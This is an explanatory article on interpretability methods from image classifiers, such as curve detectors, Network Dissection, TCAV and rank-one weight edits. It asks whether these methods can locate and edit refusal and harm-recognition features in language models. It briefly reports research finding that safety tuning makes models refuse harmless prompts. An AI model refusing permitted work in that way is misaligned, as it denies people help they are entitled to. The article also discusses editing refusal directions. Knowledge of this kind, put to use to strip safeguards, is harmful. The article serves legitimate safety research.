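# Locating and editing refusal and harm-recognition features in language models with methods from image networks

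## Image networks, language models and the question of transfer

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes internally. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, and nobody writes down what each one does. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers between about 2017 and 2021, a good part of it published in the online journal *Distill*. Researchers found parts of these networks that responded to recognisable things such as curves, wheels and dogs' heads, traced how some of those parts combined to form others, and in a few cases edited them.

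A chat assistant built on a language model answers most requests and declines some, such as those for help with a crime. Some part of its computation must distinguish between them, and a developer would like to find that part, check what activates it, and adjust it without affecting anything else. The methods from image networks look suited to this task, though whether they transfer depends on how the two kinds of network work and what each learns in training.

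### Convolutional networks

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, which the *Distill* researchers used for most of their circuit work. The network takes a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, passes it through 22 layers of weights, and outputs a probability for each of 1000 categories.

Most of those layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer keeps its values on a grid laid over the image, with many numbers at each grid position, one per channel. To compute an output channel, the layer uses a filter, a small block of weights that covers, say, 5 by 5 neighbouring positions. It places the filter over one position, multiplies the values underneath by the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Then it does the same at every other position with the same weights. For output channel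 $c$ at position $p$:

$$y_c(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_c + \sum_{c'}\sum_{u} w_{c,c'}(u)\, x_{c'}(p+u)\Big)$$

Here $c'$ runs over the input channels and $u$ over the positions inside the filter. Because the weights do not depend on $p$, a filter that responds to a curve in the top left corner also responds to the same curve in the bottom right. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero, acts on each channel separately.

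Researchers treat each channel as one neuron, applied at every position of the image. One middle stage of InceptionV1 has 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, so it has 512 neurons and produces 100,352 values per image. A neuron's activation is its value on a given input, and the term also refers to the whole list of values in a layer.

Two neurons in neighbouring layers have a small grid of weights between them, with 25 numbers for a 5 by 5 filter. Activity in the earlier neuron at a given relative position raises the later neuron's activity if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read these grids directly, almost as pictures, in *Zoom In*, the introductory essay of *Distill*'s series on circuits. Many InceptionV1 filters first pass the channels through a narrower layer, so the researchers simplified by multiplying the two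 sets of weights together and ignoring the ReLU between them.

A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, treated as a single axis. If two neurons have activations 3 and 1, the activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of one on itself and zero on every other neuron in the layer.

### Transformers

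Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. That list is the token's residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put its length at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something back to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update for each token in two steps, which amount to

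$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention} + \text{MLP}$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the token's residual stream at the start of layer $l$. (The formula leaves out some rescaling and the handling of word order.)

The attention term brings in information from other tokens. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the current token with itself and every earlier token, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average what it reads at those tokens, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term works on one token at a time. It expands the stream into a list that is typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the list back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

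After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. A refusal starts like any other reply, with a high probability on certain opening words.

Each attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream. For any direction $d$, the activation $d \cdot x^{(l)}$ is therefore exactly the sum of the contributions from the starting token and from every head and MLP so far. A researcher can rank these contributions by size, but the sum doesn't show that later components computed theirs from the outputs of earlier ones.

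Other properties make a transformer harder to interpret than InceptionV1. The weights of a convolution fix which positions influence which, whereas an attention head computes its pattern anew for each text. The residual stream also has no natural axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the whole stream were rotated, along with the matrices that read and write it, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no special reason for any single entry to mean anything. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, as in a convolutional layer, so it is more reasonable to look for meaning in single neurons there. Elhage and colleagues concluded that transformers needed a "pretty different" approach from the InceptionV1 work. They analyzed models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and reported much less success with MLPs.

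### What the two kinds of network learn from

InceptionV1 learned from about 1.2 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1000 categories. People supplied those labels, largely through crowdsourcing services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). The categories are narrow enough that Siberian husky and Eskimo dog are separate labels. They also affect what the network learns. Olah and colleagues found many neurons devoted to dogs, as you would expect in a network that has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog.

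A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The actual next token serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label passages as harmful or harmless. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training follows, usually in several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, lists supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference tuning, it is trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and its weights are adjusted according to a score, which may come from a second model trained to predict human rankings. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports 2.1 million supervised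 examples followed by 150,000 preference pairs for the first two stages of an Olmo 3-style recipe.

A refusal is a reply that declines the user's request. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method is quick, but it does not show whether a reply without such a phrase is harmful, so they scored harmfulness separately. Refusing also differs from recognising harm, because a model may detect that a request is dangerous and answer anyway, or decline a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one.

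Developers teach refusal mainly in post-training. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes one common method, in which developers take a request that warrants refusal, pair the model's own answer with a refusal, and mark the refusal as the better reply. Models easily learn to refuse too much. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured models after each training stage and found that the instruction tuning that made attacks less successful also made the models refuse more harmless prompts.

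Pretraining also contributes to refusal. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a variant, before any fine-tuning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that the text used at the very end of pretraining affects how much refusal survives later preference tuning. *Represented but misread* (2026) notes that the developers of some open models, including OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, have released the weights from each stage of post-training. Researchers can use these weights to look for the stage at which a refusal feature appeared.

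Refusal has also become less binary. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI, which had trained its models to either answer or decline, moved towards rewarding any safe help, including partial answers and redirections. It compares GPT-5, trained this way, with the earlier o3. Experiments that sort replies into "refused" and "answered" fit the older style of training better.

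### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks, all of which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions. A feature here is a neuron or direction whose value tracks a property that a person can state, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. After spending what they describe as thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, is understandable. They also reported exceptions, such as an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

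The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features themselves. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which some of them produce others or the output. The circuits in the essay often have fewer than a dozen features. The claim is falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

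The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The essay calls its evidence for this claim anecdotal. The group had seen a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several image networks, some of them trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. None of the networks handled language. The essay compares its claims with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

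Researchers disagree about how much depends on universality. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, hold that without it the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed. Olah and colleagues thought that without it researchers would just have to focus on a few important models. For refusal, the milder view seems right, because a company that wants to repair its own model needs to understand only that model, though it may have to start again with the next one.

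In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They find support for the version of universality in which models arrive at similar algorithms, but less for the stronger version, in which models represent things internally in the same way.

### An argument for transfer

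The three claims alone do not show that anyone can find and repair a safety behaviour in a language model. That conclusion needs more steps, and no single source sets them all out. The six premises below reconstruct the argument one step at a time, so that experiments can test each step.

1. Language models contain features for harmful content and for refusal, and researchers can pick them out. This may be harder than in InceptionV1 if a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap.
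2. The labels that researchers give these features are right. A direction labelled "harm" must track harm, and not something that happened to accompany it in the test prompts, such as violent vocabulary.
3. Researchers can trace the path from the words of a request, through these features, to the refusal.
4. The model uses the features on ordinary inputs. If a researcher pushes a model's activations along a direction and it starts refusing, the direction can cause refusal. It may still play little part when a user types a real request.
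5. The findings hold across models and across training data, including models whose developers taught refusal by different methods.
6. Changing the features changes only the intended behaviour. An edit that stops a model from refusing harmless medical questions should leave its refusals of dangerous requests, and its general ability, as they were.

The first four premises roughly follow the order that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives for reverse engineering, which is to break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. The review distinguishes this from a second approach, which starts with a human concept and looks for the part of the network that matches it. The *Distill* researchers often began with a neuron and asked what it responded to, whereas someone who studies refusal usually starts with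 the behaviour and looks for a direction that goes with it. Starting with the behaviour makes a candidate easier to find, but it also makes it easier to stop at the first one that works. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusal need not be the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

The claim that these methods transfer in full, from finding a feature to explaining it and safely changing it, needs all six premises, but some uses need fewer. A monitor that warns of harmful requests needs a correctly labelled feature, but not one that anyone can edit. An edit can succeed before anyone has traced the circuit, provided that tests show it to be local. Conversely, Barez and colleagues note that researchers may identify a mechanism, confirm that it causes a behaviour, and still be unable to control that behaviour reliably.

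The later sections test these premises, starting with image networks, where researchers could check a feature against both pictures and the weights that produced it.

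## How features were found, tested and edited in image networks

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are among the most closely studied neurons in any network. They are in an early layer, mixed3b, and each one responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels in one preferred orientation. The network learned to detect curves even though it was trained only to classify images into categories such as dog breeds and types of vehicle. Curve detectors are a useful test case because they fall between the edge detectors that almost everyone accepts exist in the first layers and the ear or face neurons that many researchers doubt exist in later ones.

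### Seven arguments that a neuron detects curves

Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. The arguments aren't specific to curves, so researchers can use them to test a claim about any feature.

The first argument uses feature visualisation, a method that builds an image to make a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats this many times. For the curve detectors, this reliably produces a picture of curves. Because each change to the image was made to raise the activation, Olah and colleagues take the result as evidence that curves cause the response.

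The second argument comes from photographs. The ImageNet images that activate a curve detector most strongly contain a curve in the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately tend to contain flatter or slightly rotated curves. Many of one detector's top images show clocks, so the researchers checked whether it was responding to the curves or to the clocks. They multiplied each input to the neuron by its weight, which gives that input's contribution to the total, and found that the curves were responsible. One researcher also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The labels agreed well with strong activations, but weak activations are far more common, and the labeller noticed no curve in many of those images. When images are weighted by activation, clear and imperfect curves make up about 55% of the neuron's activity. The researchers attributed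 much of the rest to labelling errors and noise.

Photographs rarely vary one property at a time, so for the third argument the researchers drew curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The detectors responded only near their preferred orientation, and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. The drawings also revealed a weakness in the detectors, whose activation could shift by several standard deviations after barely perceptible changes to a curve.

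For the fourth argument, the researchers rotated photographs that activate one detector. As a photograph turns, that detector's activation fades and the next detector in the family becomes active. Together, the detectors cover all 360 degrees. A clock detector should not behave this way, because a rotated clock is still a clock.

The fifth argument is that the weights leading into the neuron amount to a sensible method for detecting curves. Its main inputs are line detectors and cruder curve detectors in the layer before. Take a later neuron that detects arches, and an earlier one that detects short pieces of arch. The 5 by 5 weights between them might look like this (the values are invented, but the pattern is the one Olah and colleagues describe):

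$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & -1 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & 2 & 3 & 2 & -1\\ 2 & -1 & -1 & -1 & 2\\ -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The positive weights form an arch, and the later neuron activates only when the earlier neuron responds at several places along it. Suppose the constant added to the sum is −4. An arch in the image gives the earlier neuron an activation of 1 at each of the five positive positions, so the later neuron gets 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 7. A short piece of curve at the top of the arch alone gives 3 − 4 = −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. A straight line along the second row activates the earlier neuron only weakly, say 0.5 at each position, so the total is 0.5 × (−1 + 2 + 3 + 2 − 1) − 4 = −1.5, which also becomes zero.

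Earlier neurons that detect the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arch. If those weights are −2, a busy texture that activates both earlier neurons at all five positions gives 11 − 10 − 4 = −3, so the later neuron does not activate. In the real network, Olah and colleagues found that these patterns of weights rotate with the detector's preferred orientation. They saw no sign that anything else activates the detector, though they could not explain many of the smaller weights.

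The sixth argument is that the later neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, all of which can be built from curves.

The seventh is a replacement written by hand. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The researchers set these weights from their understanding of the circuit, without copying the originals. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the two sets of detectors on drawn curves and found that the artificial ones approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The replacement has about 50,000 weights and is less robust than the original to variations in colour and texture. It shows that the proposed method is enough to detect curves,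 but not that the original neurons do nothing else. Olah and colleagues accept that some rare second stimulus might still activate them.

This is a lot of evidence for about ten neurons. The group had expected the work to take a week, and it took months.

### When optimised images mislead

*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* labels neurons with optimised images instead of numbers, much as a programmer gives a variable a readable name. The *Distill* researchers add that an image may not capture everything its neuron does.

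Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a neuron's feature visualisation can look very different from what the neuron responds to in photographs. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during optimisation. They then added a neuron that copies, for example, the output neuron for feathers on photographs and the one for donuts on synthetic images. The new neuron responds to feathers in photographs, but feature visualisation produces a donut. Doing this to the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they made all 512 neurons of one layer produce nearly identical visualisations with no loss of accuracy.

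These results require tampering with the network, so Geirhos and colleagues' test of an unmodified InceptionV1 is more relevant here. They created an optimised image for each output category and compared its activations, layer by layer, with those from photographs of the same category. On their scale, two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. The group also proved that knowing which inputs give a function its highest and lowest values is not, in general, enough to predict its value at other inputs. They recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

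This weakens one of the seven arguments for the curve detectors. The test covered neurons in the last layer, not those in mixed3b, and the photographs, drawings and weights support the same label without any optimised image. The test matters more for complex features. Olah and colleagues thought that an optimised image and the top photographs together already made quite a strong case that a neuron detects dogs' heads, and they noted that drawings become laborious for features that complex.

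Optimised images can be accurate but still hard to interpret, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues call these neurons polysemantic. For example, InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars. Its optimised images show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies, so it does not detect some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read, since a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could represent any of 25 relations.

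The essay also traces one such mixture back to a neuron in layer mixed4c that detects cars, using windows near the top of its receptive field and wheels near the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in a single car neuron. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and interpret it as a way to save neurons, which works as long as dogs and cars seldom appear together. In 2020 Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including a much larger share of those in the early layers.

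### Labelling neurons automatically and removing them

Network Dissection replaces the months of study with an automatic comparison. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 types of scene. For each neuron, they marked the image positions where its activation was in its top 1%. A second network, trained to outline objects, marked the positions that showed each of 1,825 concepts, such as trees, wheels or the colour red. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU) of the two areas across all images:

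$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{positions where the neuron is active and the concept is present}}{\text{positions where either is true}}$$

If a neuron is active at 100 positions, a concept is present at 200, and they overlap at 50, the intersection over union (IoU) is 50/250, or 20%. Each neuron gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 4%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because each neuron counts as active at only 1% of all positions. For a concept present at 10% of positions, even a neuron active only where the concept is present would score 10%.

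Bau and colleagues found neurons that matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours among the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer. Neuron 150 matched airplanes with an intersection over union (IoU) of 9.0%, although the training labels included airfields and hangars but no airplanes. On ImageNet, which the network had never seen, a threshold on this neuron's activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

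The method can only assign labels from its list, so a neuron that detects something else gets the nearest match or none. The outlining network also makes many mistakes. The 1% threshold discards the weaker activations, which were the hardest to explain in the curve detectors.

A label does not establish that the network uses the neuron. To test this, Bau and colleagues set neurons to zero without retraining, and measured how well the network still distinguished each type of scene from all the others. The four neurons whose removal did most harm to the recognition of ski resorts turned out to be detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing just those four cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. They then removed larger groups, ranking the neurons on training images and testing on new ones:

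| Neurons removed, out of 512 | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 others | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other types of scene followed the same pattern. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important neurons reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. Bau and colleagues concluded that the match between neurons and concepts is not a coincidence. The labels found for ski resorts are stronger evidence for this because the ranking did not use the labels.

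Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. For each neuron they took its average activation on the category that excites it most, $\mu_{\max}$, and its average on all other categories, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$, and computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

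A neuron's selectivity is 1 if it responds to only one category and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one by one and recorded how much the network's overall error grew. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the increase in error (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to increase the error less. If that holds generally, researchers may be wrong to focus on the neurons that are easiest to name.

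Much of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. In the ski-resort experiment, overall accuracy fell by less than one point, so a test of overall accuracy would have missed those 20 neurons almost entirely. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) makes this point in reply to Morcos and colleagues. It compares neurons with directions chosen by randomly rotating the layer's axes. Removing a neuron does more concentrated damage to particular categories than removing a random direction, but the difference in overall accuracy is small.

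A neuron can be selective for a feature without being selective for a category. Curves appear in photographs of nearly everything, so a perfect curve detector would have low selectivity for any category. Morcos and colleagues say that they tested selectivity for categories, not features. Bau and colleagues found that the neurons that best matched a concept tended to be important to many categories of scene, which is consistent with both sets of results.

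Removing single neurons can also mislead, because if two neurons carry the same information, removing either one does nothing and both look useless. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that this redundancy may explain some of the conflicting findings. It adds that ablation in a finished network can't show whether the network needed selective neurons in order to learn. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment that avoids this second problem by penalising selectivity during training, and counts the results among those that cast doubt on the importance of selectivity. The same review mentions a 2019 study of language, in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. There is therefore good evidence that particular neurons matter for particular decisions, but still only weak evidence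 that selective neurons matter in general.

Bau and colleagues ran similar experiments on a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image. In a GAN trained on photographs of churches, they removed the 20 neurons that best matched trees. The area covered by trees in 10,000 images shrank by 53.3%, and the generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door neurons added doors to walls but hardly ever to trees or sky, so the surroundings evidently affected how later layers used these neurons. In another GAN, windows often appeared while the neuron that best matched them was inactive. Because a neuron may correlate strongly with an object without causing it to appear, *GAN Dissection* (2018) also selects neurons by the measured effect of changing them.

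### Finding a direction from examples

Network Dissection identifies concepts in single neurons. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, so it can handle a concept that the network spreads over many neurons.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. The researcher collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. It does so with a flat boundary, and the direction $v$ at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector. Next, for each photograph of a zebra, the researcher calculates how much the network's zebra score $h$ would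 change if the activation $a$ moved slightly along that direction:

$$S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive. To check that the score isn't due to chance, the researcher repeats the procedure with different random pictures and compares the resulting scores with those of directions learned from random pictures alone.

This approach starts with a concept a person has chosen, as does most work on refusal. The direction it finds can be mislabelled. If all the striped pictures were taken outdoors and the random ones indoors, the classifier may find a direction for daylight, and the test against random directions won't reveal the mistake. The score also measures only the effect of a very small push along $v$. A network can be sensitive to that push even if its activations seldom vary much along $v$ on real photographs, so the score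 is weaker evidence of use than an ablation on those photographs.

### Rewriting the weights

Editing a network is the most demanding test of an explanation, because it requires predicting what will change and what will stay the same. InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons accept input from both. If this explanation is right, deleting a detector on one side should affect only animals facing that way. Olah reports that deleting the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that face right.

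Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, edited a GAN without tracing a circuit first. They treat a layer as a memory. The activations arriving at one position form a key $k$, and the layer's weights $W$ turn it into a value $v = Wk$, which later layers draw as part of the image. To replace domes with trees, they need the key for a dome, $k_*$, to return the value for a tree, $v_*$, while the layer's response to every other key changes as little as possible. For a purely linear layer the solution that minimises the squared error is

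$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Here $C$ is the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over the layer's usual keys and measures how they vary together. The column $\Lambda$ is chosen to make $W'k_* = v_*$. This is called a rank-one edit because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same list of numbers. For any other key $k$, the edit changes the output by $\Lambda$ times the number $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k$, so the output stays the same when that number is zero. Inputs that resemble a dome in the relevant respects change along with the domes. Real layers include nonlinear steps, so the researchers keep this form of edit and find $\Lambda$ by optimisation.

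They compared the method with fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights through ordinary training. The side-effect column below shows how much the image visibly changed outside the edited region, on a perceptual scale where identical images score zero.

| Edit | Success, rank-one edit | Success, fine-tuning | Side effects, rank-one edit | Side effects, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domes to spires (share of dome area changed) | 92.0% | 41.2% | 0.02 | 0.36 |
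| Domes to trees (share of dome area changed) | 48.7% | 10.2% | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Adding smiles (share of faces smiling, 78.4% before) | 84.4% | 85.8% | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The rank-one edits had far smaller side effects in all three cases, but they were not always thorough. About half of the dome area did not turn into trees, and the smile edit added only six percentage points.

Another experiment compared rewriting with removing neurons. The church GAN had learned to imitate the watermarks on stock photographs. Of 1,000 images it generated, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. Setting the 30 neurons most associated with watermark text to zero removed all the marks in the middle but left six at the bottom. Zeroing 60 neurons still left four and began to distort the buildings. A rank-one edit removed every mark and changed little else. The researchers also reversed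 a rule in a GAN that generates kitchens. Adding a bright window to a wall normally adds a reflection on the table. After a rank-one edit based on 15 pairs of scenes, adding a window made the reflection dimmer.

Classifiers are a stricter test of editing than generators, because their outputs can be right or wrong. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, used the same kind of edit on a VGG-16 network that often failed to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one photograph of a police van and pasted snow over the road. They used the activations for the snowy road just before the chosen layer as the key, and the activations for the original road just after it as the value. The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow, whereas fine-tuning on the same example did not.

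Santurkar and colleagues then checked for damage in the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, where it was most likely. Accuracy on these images fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, which is three fewer correct classifications. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and they caution that the edit would be a mistake if some category depended on snow.

Their other example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A piece of paper with "iPod" written on it made CLIP classify household objects as iPods. Mapping the written word to a blank area, again from a single example, fixed all of these errors. Fine-tuning also fixed many of them but tended to create new ones, such as linking the word "iPod" to the object used as the example.

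In a larger set of artificial tests, edits based on three examples often cut errors by more than 20 percentage points in categories that the examples did not include. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it fixed in those categories. Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and other settings using separate validation images, and considered only settings that lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.25 points. Part of the reason the edits had little effect on other predictions was therefore this selection, which is reasonable but requires a good test of what should stay the same. Researchers later adapted the rank-one edit to change facts in language models, in a method called ROME.

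These edits needed only a few examples of the concept, a suitable layer and a measure of side effects. None of them required evidence as extensive as the seven arguments for curve detectors.

### The seven arguments applied to text

The same tests can be applied to a claimed harm or refusal feature in a language model. Reading real passages and writing test prompts require little change from the methods used on images. The passages should include ones that activate the feature weakly as well as strongly, because the main evidence against curve detectors often responding to something else as well came from sorting photographs across the whole range of activations. Tracing weights and rebuilding a circuit by hand are much harder in a transformer. Ablations and edits also test whether the model uses the feature, which can't be determined from a correct label alone.

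| Argument | Equivalent for a harm or refusal feature | Can researchers attempt it on text? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | Search for the text that activates the feature most | In part. Pixels can change gradually, but a token can only be swapped for another, and the winning text may be nonsense. |
| Dataset examples | Read real passages that activate the feature strongly, moderately and weakly | Yes |
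| Synthetic curves | Write prompts that differ in one respect, such as a violent word in a harmless and a harmful request | Yes |
| Rotation | Rephrase or translate a request, or make it more dangerous in small steps | In part. Meaning has no natural scale like an angle, and there may be no family of features to cover it. |
| Weights that build the feature | Trace the path from the words of the request to the feature | In part. Attention patterns change with each text, and every earlier layer can contribute. |
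| Later units that use it | Find the heads and MLPs that read the feature and affect the reply | In part. Every later layer can read the residual stream. |
| Hand-written replacement | Set weights by hand that reproduce the feature's behaviour | Hardest of all. Someone would first have to build the features for word meaning and intent that it depends on. |

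## What counts as a feature in a language model

To apply these tests to harm or refusal, researchers must first choose what to test. In InceptionV1, they usually tested neurons. A transformer has three candidates: a neuron in an MLP; a direction in the residual stream or another list of activations; and a latent, which is one of many directions that a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, learns from the model's activations. The choice matters because a model can represent dangerous chemistry without having a single neuron that does so.

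Researchers also disagree about what would make any of these a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider defining a feature as a property that people can understand, but think this excludes too much, since a model of protein folding might track a structure that chemists have no name for. They prefer to call something a feature if a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to it. The first definition is more practical for work on refusal, because people who edit a safety behaviour need to know what they are changing. However, they could then miss a property that the model uses to sort requests but that nobody has thought of.

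### Neurons and favoured axes

A convolutional layer applies the ReLU to each channel separately. Suppose two channels have sums of 1 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 1 and 0. If someone rotated this pair of numbers counterclockwise by 45 degrees, applied the ReLU and rotated the result back, they would get 1 and −1 instead. The ReLU therefore makes the channel axes different from all others, which encourages features to line up with them during training but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, and usually reserve the word "neuron" for layers that have one.

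The residual stream has no such step, and the model's matrices could absorb any rotation of it, so the architecture gives no entry a special role. In trained models, however, some entries do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 1,280 entries per token and found that, in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of them sometimes took extreme values. When they trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, the models performed just as well, and the unusual spread of values disappeared from the stream. The main suspected cause is Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. The extreme entries are therefore probably a by-product of training and give little reason to look for concepts in single entries.

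MLP neurons, like convolutional channels, do have favoured axes, but the shorter list that the MLP adds to the stream does not.

### Superposition

Neurons can line up with features only if there are enough neurons. Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

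$$W_1=(1,\,0),\qquad W_2=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad W_3=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The activation $h$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. A later layer reads feature $i$ by computing $W_i\cdot h$. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. This unwanted −0.5 is called interference.

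| Values of the three features | Activation $h$ | Readings | Readings after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. With two, the readings are too low and the weaker feature may vanish. With all three, the features cancel out. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 1% of the cases where any is active. That share rises to 57% if each is active half the time.

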